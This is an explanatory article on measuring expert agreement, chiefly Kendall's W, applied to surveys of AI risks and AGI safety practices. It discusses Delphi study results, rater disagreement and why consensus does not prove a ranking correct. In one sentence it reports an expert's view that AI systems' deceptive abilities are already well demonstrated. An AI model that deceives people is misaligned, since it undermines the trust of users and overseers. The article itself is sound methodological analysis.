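When two camps of unequal size have opposite rankings, W can be calculated by treating each ranking as an arrow of length 1. If 70% of the arrows point one way and 30% point the opposite way, their average has length 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and W is the square of that, 0.16. A 60/40 split gives 0.04, and a 90/10 split gives 0.64. The pooled ranking is the larger camp's order in every case, even if the split is 51 to 49.

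A W of 0.16 could also come from a panel with no camps, whose members all share a slight tendency towards the same order. With a hundred raters, the mean correlation between pairs is 0.15 in both cases. In the panel without camps, most pairs have correlations scattered around that figure, whereas in the split panel 58% of pairs have a correlation of 1 and the other 42% have −1. Readers could see which kind of panel it was if they were shown all the pairwise correlations and not just the mean. The difference affects what to do next, because experts with a faint common tendency may need better information, while two camps may have different values or different theories of how AI will develop, and an average of their rankings describes neither camp.

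In real data, opposing groups are rarely exact opposites, as Legendre's full set of mites illustrates. The 35 species in the peat had a W of only 0.069, with a p-value of 0.0001. Legendre called this "not a very interesting conclusion" for anyone who wanted to use the mites as indicators of their environment. Sorting the species by their correlations produced one group of 24, with a W of 0.31, and another of 11, with a W of 0.29. The larger group became less abundant as the peat became wetter, and the smaller group became more abundant.

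Pooling the groups had hidden this. When Legendre added up the abundances of all 35 species, environmental conditions explained only 13% of the variation in the total from place to place. When the total included only the 20 species that agreed best within the larger group, environmental conditions explained 73%. A pooled ranking of AI risks could lose information in the same way if it combined, say, experts who put present harms first with experts who put future catastrophes first.

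### Measures that answer other questions

Several other measures take account of the level of the scores. The simplest is the share of answers to an item that fall near the median, which shows whether the experts gave that item about the same score. A related index, r_wg, compares the variance of an item's scores with the variance of random answers in which every point on the scale is equally likely, which is 2 for a five-point scale. O'Neill (2017), in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*, explains that r_wg is 1 when all raters give the same score and 0 when their scores vary as much as random ones. It can be negative. If half of a large panel gives a risk a 1 and half gives it a 5, r_wg is about −1. Some researchers reset negative values to 0, but O'Neill points out that this discards information, and here it would hide the panel's split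 into two opposed groups.

*Weighted kappa* measures how closely two raters' scores match after allowing for chance, with larger penalties for larger gaps. *Krippendorff's alpha* is a similar measure that works for any number of raters, even when some ratings are missing. It compares the disagreement among scores for the same item with the disagreement expected if all the scores were assigned to items at random. The *intraclass correlation* estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between items rather than from differences between raters or noise. One version counts it as disagreement when some raters score consistently higher than others, and another version ignores this.

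The table applies these measures to two small panels. In the first, one expert scores three risks 5, 4 and 3, and the other scores them 3, 2 and 1. The second is the panel of five experts who endorse all five safety practices.

| Measure | What it asks | Same order, two points apart | All practices endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | Do raters order the items alike? | 1 | 0 |
| Share of answers within half a point of the median | Do raters give this item about the same score? | 0% | 80% |
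| r_wg | Do scores for this item vary less than random ones? | 0 | 0.9 |
| Weighted kappa, squared penalties | Do two raters' scores match better than by chance? | 0.25 | −0.25 for each pair |
| Krippendorff's alpha, equal intervals | Do all raters' scores match better than by chance? | 0 | −0.2 |
| Intraclass correlation, level ignored | Do items account for the variation, apart from raters' levels? | 1 | −0.25 |
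| Intraclass correlation, level counted | Do items account for the variation in the scores? | 0.33 | −0.33 |

For the two experts who rank the items in the same order, W and the intraclass correlation that ignores level are both 1, and the other measures are much lower. But replacing W with kappa, alpha or an intraclass correlation does not help with the panel that endorses everything. All of these are negative there because they measure agreement about differences between items, and this panel sees hardly any differences. Only the two item-by-item measures show the endorsement.

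Stemler warns, however, that simple percentages of agreement are misleadingly high when nearly all answers fall in one category. If experts habitually score every AI risk 4 or 5, a high share of answers near the median may reflect how they use the scale more than what they think of any particular risk. Kappa corrects for this kind of chance agreement, but the correction depends on how often raters use each category, so kappa values from different studies are hard to compare.

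### What to report beside W

A report should give the number of raters, which readers need to interpret W, and the number of items, which they also need to test it. It should include the mean Spearman correlation, which readers can compare across panels, and state how the analyst handled ties and missing answers. For a panel of fewer than 20 raters, the p-value should come from an F test or a permutation test. If there were several rounds, W for the first is also worth reporting, because the experts had not yet seen one another's answers.

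Showing whether experts agree on the level of their ratings requires separate figures for each item. *Factors Influencing Consultant Knee Surgeons' Decision Making*, a Delphi study on knee injuries, calculates the median, the interquartile range and the percentage of surgeons who agreed with each statement, as well as W. For probabilities, the lowest and highest estimates are also worth reporting, because W can be 1 even when experts' estimates of the same risk differ by a factor of a hundred.

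The report can reveal camps by showing the correlations between all pairs of raters, grouped by similarity. The R package vegan has a function, described in vegan's *Kendall coefficient of concordance*, that gives each rater's mean correlation with the rest of the group. A rater with a negative mean ranks against the majority. These means will not always reveal a second camp. Legendre found in simulations that tests of individual raters could not tell two groups apart, so the analyst has to look for groups first.

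Readers also need to know where in the list the experts disagree. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026), experts ranked eight code samples by difficulty, and W rose from 0.74 to 0.85 and then 0.93 over three rounds. The paper also sorts all 28 pairs of samples into those that every expert put in the same order, those where some experts saw a tie, and those where experts directly contradicted one another. Sorting pairs of AI risks this way would show whether the experts disagree about which risks belong at the top or only about the order of the ones near the bottom.

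## How far experts agree about AI risks and safety practices

AI experts broadly agree that many AI risks are serious and that most proposed safety practices are worth adopting. They agree much less about which risks should come first. Published values of W for such rankings are hard to find, so the evidence is mostly averages and percentages, though some are detailed enough to estimate W roughly.

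### The MIT-led Delphi study

The most detailed evidence about risks comes from the Delphi study that Saeri and colleagues published in June 2026, which recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. The team invited 826 people whom it found through its own database or other participants' nominations, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. Other experts volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. To qualify, an expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Universities employed 102 of the experts, governments 12 and frontier AI companies 9.

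The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario with no new efforts to reduce the risk, and again for a scenario with pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. They also scored seven kinds of actor, such as AI developers and users, on how vulnerable they were to each risk and how responsible they were for addressing it. They scored 14 economic sectors on vulnerability only.

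Experts could revise their ratings between rounds, which tends to bring answers closer together. The later questionnaires came with each expert's earlier answers already filled in, so an unchanged answer could mean either that the expert had reconsidered it and kept it or that they had moved on without reconsidering it.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design. Saeri and colleagues say that the bank did not influence how they collected, analysed or reported the data. Two of the bank's employees and many members of the panel are among the paper's co-authors.

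The panel's average probability of a catastrophe under business as usual was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. MIT's web summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, states in its first takeaway that these 18 risks "carry" such a probability, and attributes the figure to experts only in the sentence below. Saeri and colleagues are more cautious in their paper, noting that their panelists are specialists in AI risk with no track record as forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America.

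### A top five separated by 0.05 points

The study's best-known result is its list of the five most severe risks. The table gives the panel's averages under business as usual.

| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Average severity (1 to 5) | Average probability of catastrophe (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) |
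| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can, for instance, deceive people or help design weapons, whether the harm comes from misuse or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems.

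The five averages lie between 3.44 and 3.49, so the order within the list matters very little. Three of the risks have the same average to two decimal places. The executive summary nevertheless leaves competitive dynamics out of its "highest-severity risks" and includes false information, which scored lower.

Each average also comes from a different group of experts, because they rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise. The 68 who rated competitive dynamics may be more pessimistic or optimistic in general than the 84 who rated weapons and cyberattacks. A gap of 0.05 could easily be due to who answered rather than any difference between the risks.

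An average severity also doesn't show how an expert spread the 100 points. An expert who puts 50 points on level 3 ("substantial") and 50 on level 4 ("severe") has an average of 3.5 and gives catastrophe (level 5) no chance. Another who puts 25 points on each of levels 2 to 5 has the same average but gives catastrophe a 25% chance. This is why false information can have almost the same average severity as dangerous capabilities but a much lower probability of catastrophe.

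When the same five risks are ranked by probability of catastrophe, competitive dynamics comes fourth instead of tying for first. The order changes again in the scenario with pragmatic mitigations, where the probability for competitive dynamics falls to 7%. Environmental harm, which is not in the top five for severity, has a probability of 12% in that scenario, the same as dangerous capabilities and the same as weapons and cyberattacks. Only 34 experts claimed expertise in environmental harm, the fewest for any risk.

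The panel's average severity ratings differed much more between the two scenarios than among the leading risks. When experts assumed pragmatic mitigations, average severity fell for all 24 risks, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The smallest drop is about seven times the gap between the first and fifth risks on the list.

### What experts were most concerned about

In one question, Saeri and colleagues asked every panel member, regardless of expertise, to pick up to three risks that concerned them most over the next five years. Only 26.8% of experts chose the top risk, weapons and cyberattacks. Power centralisation followed with 23.5%, then disinformation and influence with 22.1%, and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities with 21.6% each. Saeri and colleagues describe this as "dispersion rather than consensus".

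They don't give a W for these answers, but the percentages put limits on it. Suppose every expert picked exactly three risks. We can treat those three as tied at the top of a ranking and the other 21 as tied at the bottom. W is lowest if the picks outside the top five were spread evenly over the other 19 risks, and highest if they fell on as few risks as possible, with none of those risks picked by more than 21.6% of experts. With the correction for ties, W must lie between about 0.03 and 0.11. Even the upper limit is close to what Schmidt called very weak agreement.

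Two people who each pick three of 24 risks at random will have 0.375 picks in common on average. Two members of this panel would have had between 0.44 and 0.65 in common on average, which is more than chance would produce, but they would usually have shared only one risk or none.

The experts may have chosen different risks without disagreeing strongly about the risks themselves. Someone who considers ten risks about equally worrying still has to choose three, and another expert with the same view may choose a different three. But because their choices differed, a list of the panel's top concerns is a poor guide to any one member's list.

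Three risks ranked in the top five for both concern and severity: weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation and dangerous capabilities. The two rankings differed more for lower-placed risks, such as overreliance on AI and its unsafe use, which came eighth for concern but twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may be more salient, or that experts care about things the severity scale does not fully capture. The two questions also had different respondents, since only the 111 experts who claimed expertise in overreliance could rate its severity.

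### Consensus on the extremes

For vulnerability and responsibility, the study required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and a majority to be exactly on it to count as consensus. The required majority is more than 60% in the methods section but more than 50% in the supplement, so a rating with 55% of answers on the median could meet only the supplement's threshold.

Consensus was much more common at the top of the scale than in the middle. For actors' vulnerability, 81% of ratings with a median of 5 ("extremely vulnerable") met the threshold, compared with 14% of those with a median of 3 ("moderately vulnerable"). The experts generally agreed, for example, that users and members of the public were highly vulnerable and that companies supplying computing power and data were not. On responsibility, they agreed most about who should take the lead, usually the developers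 of general-purpose AI and the bodies that govern it.

The scale itself may explain part of this pattern. If the median is 5, more than half of the answers must be 5, because no higher score exists, so the rating automatically meets a 50% requirement. A rating with a median of 3 might not meet it, since 30% of the experts could answer 3 while the rest divide between higher and lower scores. The other part of the threshold is easier to meet when the median is 3, because answers of 2, 3 and 4 are all within one point of it, whereas only 4 and 5 are within one point of 5. The scale probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 81% and 14%, but the gap isn't an exact measure of how much more the experts agreed about extreme cases.

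Saeri and colleagues did not apply a consensus threshold to severity, because the experts gave distributions rather than single scores. Typical scores clustered around "substantial" harm, but the experts disagreed sharply about how likely a catastrophe was. They disagreed more about risks without a historical record, including misalignment (AI systems acting against human goals), dangerous capabilities and power centralisation. Two of these three risks are in the top five.

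Readers can learn little about an AI risk from an average probability alone, because the average doesn't show whether the experts agree. If every expert gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the average would be 21.5%, but it would also be 21.5% if four-fifths of them said 5% and the rest said 87.5%. A government might respond to both panels in the same way, but only the first panel would have agreed on an estimate.

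The comments experts wrote alongside their ratings show several kinds of disagreement. On misalignment, one expert doubted that any AI system was yet advanced enough to create its own goals, while others thought deceptive abilities were already well demonstrated. Evidence could in principle settle that dispute. In other cases, the experts seem to have read the question differently. One asked whether the harm from a kidney test that works less well for some patients should be the total number of deaths or only the deaths that a realistic alternative would have prevented.

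Disagreements over responsibility were largely about values. One expert compared AI to a knife and argued that users should bear more responsibility than the makers of a general-purpose technology. Another thought that "upstream" companies were far more responsible, as social media platforms are for misinformation. Saeri and colleagues also regard disagreement over responsibility as mostly normative, but they regard disagreement over vulnerability as mostly factual, so more data would help resolve disagreement over vulnerability but probably not over responsibility.

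### Why the severity ratings have no W

Neither the paper nor its account of the study's design reports a W for the severity ratings, because W needs complete rankings and the experts rated only the risks within their own specialities. Between 34 and 163 experts covered each risk. Adding up the numbers who claimed expertise gives 2,296 expert–risk pairs, or about eight of the 24 risks per expert. In a grid of all 272 experts and 24 risks, roughly two-thirds of the cells would be empty.

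The overlap between experts is even smaller, with two randomly chosen panel members having only about three risks in common on average. With three items and no ties, a Spearman correlation can take only four values (−1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1), so most of the correlations would be too crude to interpret. For many pairs, the correlation could not be calculated because they share one risk or none.

Durbin's version of W handles partial rankings only if the design is balanced. The design here was unbalanced because the experts chose which risks to rate, and nearly five times as many claimed expertise in the transparency of AI systems as in environmental harm. Giving unrated risks a middle rank would be worse, because it would treat a missing rating as a judgement that the risk was of average severity.

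Asking experts to rate only the risks they know about is sensible, even though it makes agreement hard to measure. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could calculate Krippendorff's alpha, which can be calculated when some ratings are missing. They could also calculate W for a smaller group of experts who all rated the same risks, although that group would be unusual in claiming such wide expertise. A future survey could avoid this problem by asking every expert to rank a short common list in addition to rating their own specialities. The design team did not ask for a full ranking of all 24 risks because they expected it to be tiring and to produce unreliable answers towards the bottom of the list. In pilot tests, experts also found it artificial to rank risks beyond the top few.

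### Near-unanimous support for safety practices in 2023

The Delphi panel did not judge which measures would reduce the risks. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known survey on that question, which predates the panel. Of the 92 experts invited in April and May 2023, 51 responded. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Respondents rated 50 practices that "AGI labs" (companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic) might adopt, scoring each from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

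On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a practice and 4.6% disagreed. Seven practices each had 98% support: risk assessments before deployment, tests for dangerous capabilities, third-party audits, safety restrictions on how people use a model, monitoring of deployed systems, reviews of research for potential harms before publication, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

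Notifying other labs before deploying a powerful model was the only practice that did not win majority support. About 42% of those who answered supported it, 29% were neutral, 16% did not know, and only 13% were opposed. A rule against releasing models much more capable than any existing one drew the most opposition, at 16.2%.

These figures show that respondents approved of the practices, not that they agreed on priorities. Respondents judged each practice separately, so they could support all 50 without choosing among them. The highest averages were 1.9 out of 2, so roughly nine in ten respondents gave the top score. A company that could adopt only ten of the practices would learn little from this about where to start. W for this survey might well be low, for the same reason that it was 0 in the panel that endorsed all five safety practices. Schuett and colleagues published the survey data,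 so readers can check this, at least for the 30 practices that every respondent had to rate.

The averages also combine groups that seem to have had different priorities:

| Practice | Labs | Academia | Civil society | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrutiny by other labs | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Notifying a state actor before deployment | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Notifying other labs before deployment | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

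Lab employees preferred scrutiny by other labs to notifying the state, while academics and people from civil society preferred the reverse. The overall averages of 0.7 and 0.9 make the two practices look about equally popular. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the groups were small (25 people from labs, 13 from academia and 13 from civil society), so the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

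Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording of the practices raised the level of agreement. They call this "a feature, not a bug", because broad support for a principle gives companies and regulators a basis for working out the details. The scores are consistent with their suspicion. Support averaged 1.8 for unspecified safety restrictions, but 1.3 for releasing a model in stages and 1.2 for considering access only through a controlled interface. Similarly, support averaged 1.9 for testing for dangerous capabilities, but 1.6 for pausing development after finding them, and 1.4 among the lab employees who would have to carry out the pause.

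In 2025 the Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public reviews of research, published two evaluations of the survey. Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025) report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that both evaluators rated the paper highly, though one had a minor conflict of interest. *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety*, a post quoting both reviews, lists among their main criticisms that more than 40% of respondents worked at AGI labs and that the sample may have over-represented people who already favoured strict safety norms. Another was that the survey took some of its practices from what labs were already doing or planning, so lab employees were partly endorsing their own employers' policies.

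The evaluators' other criticism was that the survey measured "agreement in principle". One evaluator asked whether respondents would still support red teaming or outside audits if these significantly delayed a product. A survey could test this by naming a drawback of each practice, such as a delay, or by asking respondents to choose between practices. Either change would probably lower the percentage of respondents who support each practice, but the answers would be more useful to someone deciding what to do first.

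### Psychiatrists who disagreed about the same answers

Experts who rate broad categories such as "misalignment" may have different events in mind. Raters who read the same text should have an easier task. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) gave three psychiatrists 360 answers that AI models had written to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists first attended a 90-minute session to discuss the scales and practise using them, then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and the severity of any potential harm.

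Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, where values below 0.40 are conventionally considered poor. The reliability of a single rater ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight factors. Averaging all three psychiatrists' scores raised it to between 0.22 and 0.56, so even the average was not very reliable.

Unlike W, this version of the coefficient counts it as disagreement when one rater generally gives higher scores than another. Some of the disagreement came from such differences, as the three psychiatrists' overall averages were 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64. The gap was widest on "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", which covered how clearly an answer acknowledged the limits of AI. One psychiatrist averaged 3.82 on this factor and another 2.13.

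Adjusting for these different levels would still not make the boundaries scores agree. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers (92%), which leaves almost no ranking for another rater to match. That psychiatrist also gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where the more lenient one gave a 4. Jafari and colleagues stress this figure, but it is only slightly above 92%, so the two sets of scores were nearly unrelated rather than opposed.

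Interviews showed why the scores differed. The stricter psychiatrist gave high marks for boundaries only if an answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both standards are reasonable, and each psychiatrist applied their own consistently, but they were in effect scoring different properties under the same name.

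The raters also tended to disagree more where mistakes would matter more. Scores differed from the three raters' mean by an average of 0.60 points for answers that risked encouraging suicidal thoughts, and 0.46 points for answers that risked punishing behaviour related to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. According to the paper's abstract, suicide and self-harm produced the most disagreement, although its results show very slightly more for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations. These differences are fairly small on a five-point scale. With only three raters, the study can't show how far psychiatrists in general disagree, but it does show that shared training and a detailed scoring guide don't always produce agreement.

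### Published values of W

A second medical study, which does use W, reports much higher agreement. In *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked three clinical ophthalmology researchers to score 150 chatbot answers about vision loss caused by brain diseases. With m = 3 and n = 150, W was 0.820 for safety and ranged from 0.820 to 0.844 across the five qualities they scored. The raters worked independently and did not know which model had written each answer. Li and colleagues calculated W before the raters discussed any disagreements.

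The small panel accounts for part of the W of 0.82, but the mean Spearman correlation is still high, at 0.73. The raters may have agreed more than the psychiatrists because their task was more factual and they had clinical guidelines and prepared reference answers to consult for accuracy. The two studies also used different measures, and a consistently strict rater would have lowered the psychiatrists' coefficient but not W. The published coefficients are not enough to determine how much each of these explanations contributes.

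A high W for safety does not show that the chatbots are safe. Li and colleagues warn that their safety results don't establish that any of the models is adequate for clinical use.

Their paper also reports a W of 0.314 for response times, which someone collecting values of W could mistake for a measure of agreement between experts. The calculation treats the 30 questions as raters and the five models as the items, so W measures how consistently some models were faster than others across the questions. Statisticians often use W this way, to measure the size of a difference.

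Some AI studies calculate W mainly to test its significance. *Developing a Quality Evaluation Index System for Health Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study on how to assess health chatbots, treated disagreement as acceptable if W had a p-value below 0.05 and the scores for each indicator did not vary too much around their average. The second condition helps because significance alone is a weak standard.

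Researchers have also begun to use AI models as raters of AI risks. For *Artificial Intelligence-Related Risks in Interventional Pulmonology*, Marchi and Corbetta asked five language models in August 2026 to list and rank ten risks of using AI in this branch of lung medicine. Each model wrote its own list, so there was no common set of items from which to calculate W. The researchers grouped the 50 risks into eight categories, using an AI model for the initial sorting. The top two risks on all five lists fell into the same two categories, technical errors (such as a wrong diagnosis) and excessive trust in automated advice.

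Five models from five different companies agreed closely on which risks ranked highest, but none ranked the loss of doctors' practical skills above third. In an earlier survey by Marchi and Corbetta, 118 specialists had made it their top research priority among twelve topics. The comparison is loose, because that survey was specifically about the loss of skills and a research priority is not quite the same as a serious risk.

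## Why agreement does not establish correctness

When a panel's W is high, it is tempting to conclude that its ranking is right. That conclusion depends on three premises:

1. The experts' rankings agree more than chance would explain.
2. Agreement beyond chance needs a common cause.
3. The common cause is the real order of the risks.

If all three are true, the pooled ranking should be right, or nearly right, since each expert still adds some errors of their own.

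A high, statistically significant W is good evidence that the experts agree more than they would by chance. It is reasonable to think that this agreement has a cause, which could include the experts' influence on one another in the later rounds of a Delphi study. But W does not show that the cause is the real order of the risks. The experts may agree because they read the same reports or misunderstood the question in the same way, and W would be just as high.

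*Using the DELPHI Method for Model for Role Assignment* shows how hard it can be to identify why experts agree. The researchers asked 15 experts what a company should consider when it assigns people to roles in software projects. Before the first round, they sent each expert literature related to the study. The experts may have agreed because of their long experience in the industry or because of what they had just read.

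Even if raters agree because of a real property of the items, it may not be the property that interests the reader. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) used six neural networks as raters. The items were types of adversarial attack, in which someone alters an image slightly to make a network misclassify it. For each network, Armenta ranked the attacks by coherence, which compares how far an attack moves the network's output scores with how much it changes the underlying calculation. The six rankings had a W of 0.921. But Armenta attributes the shared order to a simpler property, how far each attack pushes the image past the boundary between one classification and another. Ranking the attacks only by how far they moved the output scores produced at least as much concordance.

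### Swapping the names of the risks

The five experts who ranked risks A to F had a W of 0.858. If the true order is A to F, the experts' Spearman correlations with it are 1, 0.89, 0.89, 0.94 and 0.89, with a mean of 0.92.

Suppose every expert had swapped the ranks of A and F, of B and E, and of C and D. The six rank sums would be the same numbers but belong to different risks. A's sum would be 29 instead of 7, and F's would be 7. W depends only on the spread of the sums, so it would still be 0.858. But the pooled ranking would be reversed, and the experts' mean correlation with the truth would be −0.92.

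The result is the same if we keep the experts' original answers and reverse the true order. W remains 0.858 because its formula doesn't include the true order, but the experts' mean correlation with the true order changes from 0.92 to −0.92. If the true order were F, A, B, E, C, D, the mean correlation would be about −0.01. We therefore can't calculate a panel's accuracy from W alone, because W is the same at all these levels of accuracy.

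There are 720 ways to assign the six names to the six columns of ranks, all with the same W. The experts' mean correlation with the true order is positive in exactly half of them and negative in the other half. Real experts are unlikely to produce all 720 results with equal probability, because people who have studied AI risks for years probably don't rank them in exactly the reverse of the true order. But this is a judgement about the experts' knowledge, and W provides no evidence for it.

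Measuring accuracy requires a different calculation that also uses the true order. Minitab's software documentation, *Methods and formulas for Kendall's coefficients for Attribute Agreement Analysis*, gives the formula for W when "the true standard is not known". If the true order is known, an analyst can average Kendall's tau between each judge's ranking and that order, as described in Real Statistics' *Tc correlation between several judges and a criterion*. For the five experts, this average is 0.81 if the true order is A to F and −0.81 if it is the reverse.

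*On the correlation of a group of rankings with an external ordering* (Palachek and Schucany, 1983) introduces a method for estimating the difference between a group's agreement with an outside ranking and the agreement among its members, with a confidence interval. This comparison is meaningful only because agreement among the members does not already measure the group's accuracy.

### The limit that W does set

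W does limit how accurate the experts can be on average. If there are no ties, their mean correlation with any true order lies between −√W and √W.

The mean correlation between the experts' rankings and the true order is P divided by mV. To get P, each risk's rank sum minus the mean rank sum is multiplied by its true rank minus the average rank, and the products are added up over all the risks. V = (n³ − n)/12 is the sum of the squared deviations of the true ranks. In the example, P is 80.5 and mV is 5 × 17.5 = 87.5, so the mean correlation is 0.92.

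P lies between −√(SV) and √(SV), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Dividing √(SV) by mV gives √(S/(m²V)). The maximum of S is m²V, so S/(m²V) is W, and the limit is √W.

For the five experts, the limit is 0.926, slightly above the 0.92 they would achieve if the true order were A to F. The mean correlation with the true order must lie between −0.32 and 0.32 when W is 0.1, but can be anywhere from −0.84 to 0.84 when W is 0.7. A higher W therefore leaves room for the experts to be either more accurate or more wrong. A low W is more informative about the individual experts, because it shows that they cannot, on average, be very accurate.

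Test theory, the statistics of exams and psychological tests, has a similar rule. If a test's errors are random, its correlation with any outcome cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. A test with a reliability of 0.81 can therefore correlate with job performance, for example, at no more than 0.9, but the correlation may also be zero.

In a large panel, W is close to the mean correlation between raters, which is the reliability of a single rater, so the two limits are almost the same. In a small panel, the √W limit is looser. For example, two people who rank risks at random have an average W of 0.5. At that value, the limit allows a mean correlation with the truth of up to 0.71, although the expected correlation is 0.

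### Low agreement with an accurate pooled ranking

The √W limit applies only to the average expert, so the pooled ranking can be much more accurate than the people who contributed to it. The mean correlation between the experts' rankings and the true order equals √W times the correlation between the rank sums and the true ranks, so dividing the mean correlation by √W gives the accuracy of the rank sums.

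Suppose each expert's ranking has a correlation of 0.3 with the true order and the experts' errors are unrelated to one another. The expected correlation between two experts' rankings is then 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The table shows roughly the results expected from panels of different sizes.

| Raters | W | Correlation of the rank sums with the true ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
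| 30 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 300 | 0.09 | 0.98 |

As the panel grows, W falls and the pooled ranking becomes more accurate. A hundred of these experts would have what Schmidt calls very weak agreement, but their pooled ranking would be very accurate because their individual errors would largely cancel.

A low W is therefore not enough reason to dismiss a ranking. SPSS Tutorials, a website that teaches statistics, has an example in which five people rank six beers. It says that if the judges don't agree at all about which beers are best, "we can't possibly take their conclusions very seriously". This is fair when W is 0, because all the rank sums are then equal and there is no pooled ranking. It is also fairly good advice for a panel of five, since five weak raters would not produce an accurate ranking between them. But it would be bad advice for a hundred raters who agree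 only slightly, if their errors are independent.

That condition is essential because a W of 0.10 from a hundred experts could also come from a slight bias that they all share. Pooling the rankings would still cancel the experts' individual errors, but the pooled ranking would reproduce the shared bias very accurately.

### Siegel's warning and the "true ranking"

In *Nonparametric Statistics for the Behavioral Sciences* (1956), one of the textbooks that made W widely known, the psychologist Sidney Siegel warned that a high or significant W does not mean that the judges' orders are correct. They may all be incorrect by some outside criterion, for example because every judge used the wrong standard. Siegel added that behavioural scientists, especially psychologists, often treat a consensual order as if it were objective. The second edition, by Siegel and Castellan (1988), repeats the warning.

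The warning comes at the end of the section on W, after the formulas. The manual for Genstat, a statistics program, still refers users to that section for the tie correction. A reader who looks up only the correction could easily miss the warning.

Siegel then reports advice from Kendall that seems to point the other way. Kendall suggested that when W is significant, the order of the rank sums is the best estimate of the true ranking. "Best" here means closest to the judges' own ranks, as it does in Rider's guide. Siegel makes the advice conditional. If we accept the judges' shared standard, the rank sums give the best estimate of the true order *by that standard*. For a panel on AI risk, the standard might be how alarming each risk seems to specialists, and ranking the risks that way could give a different order from ranking them by the harm they will cause.

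Later researchers have sometimes repeated the advice without its condition. Vinay S, Aithal and Adiga (2014) developed a method for choosing between software options in *Integrating Goals After Prioritization and Evaluation* and tested it on four payment systems for an online shop. Six industry experts who did not know how the method worked ranked the same four systems. According to the paper, a W of at least 0.70 shows good agreement, and the order of the rank sums is then "the best estimate of the true ranking". W was 0.771, which is above that threshold.

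The calculation counts the researchers' own method as a seventh rater. Without it, W for the six experts is 0.744, still above the cut-off. But all six ranked the same payment system last, which alone guarantees a W of at least 0.60, however they ranked the other three. For those three systems, the experts' W is only 0.36 and their mean Spearman correlation is 0.23.

The paper also gives two different orders for its own method. The description of the method's output ranks option B second and option C third, but the comparison with the experts reverses them. W exceeds the 0.70 cut-off with either order (it is 0.755 with B second), so passing the cut-off cannot help a reader choose between them. Vinay S and colleagues are more careful elsewhere, writing that it is "not possible to precisely validate the correctness of the decision made".

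Analysts add up the ranks in the same way whether W is 0.69 or 0.70. A cut-off of 0.70 can be a sensible rule for deciding when to stop a Delphi study, but the pooled ranking is still a summary of opinions, not an estimate of the truth, when W reaches it.

The study of roles in software projects also treats agreement as evidence of correctness, with a lower threshold. It required 60% concordance because earlier studies generally accepted that figure, and it describes the elements that passed as "validated". A candidate's geographical location failed, with concordance between 50% and 60%. This shows only that the experts agreed less about location than about the other elements. The study did not test whether a company would choose better teams by ignoring location.

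### When agreement is evidence of correctness

Agreement can still be evidence that ratings are correct. The best argument for this comes from the jury theorem, which Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when a group votes on a question with two possible answers, each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and members make their mistakes independently. The majority is then more likely to be right than a single member, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

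If each expert has a 60% chance of correctly identifying the more serious of two risks, the majority of a panel of five has a 68% chance of being right. That chance rises to 85% for 25 experts and 98% for 101.

Applying the theorem to a whole ranking is harder. *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities* notes that earlier extensions to more than two options aimed to choose a single winner, whereas settings such as grant competitions and figure skating need a complete ranking. One suggestion was to treat every possible ranking as a separate option. But this does not specify how to model a judge's chance of producing each incorrect ranking, and 24 risks have more than 10²³ possible rankings.

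Comparing the risks two at a time is easier, but the majority verdicts may not form a consistent ranking. If three experts rank three risks in the orders ABC, CAB and BCA, one majority puts A above B, another puts B above C, and a third puts C above A. A list of 24 risks also contains 276 pairs, so a panel that ordered 98% of them correctly would still get about six wrong. Those would probably be pairs of similar risks, which individual experts find hardest to order.

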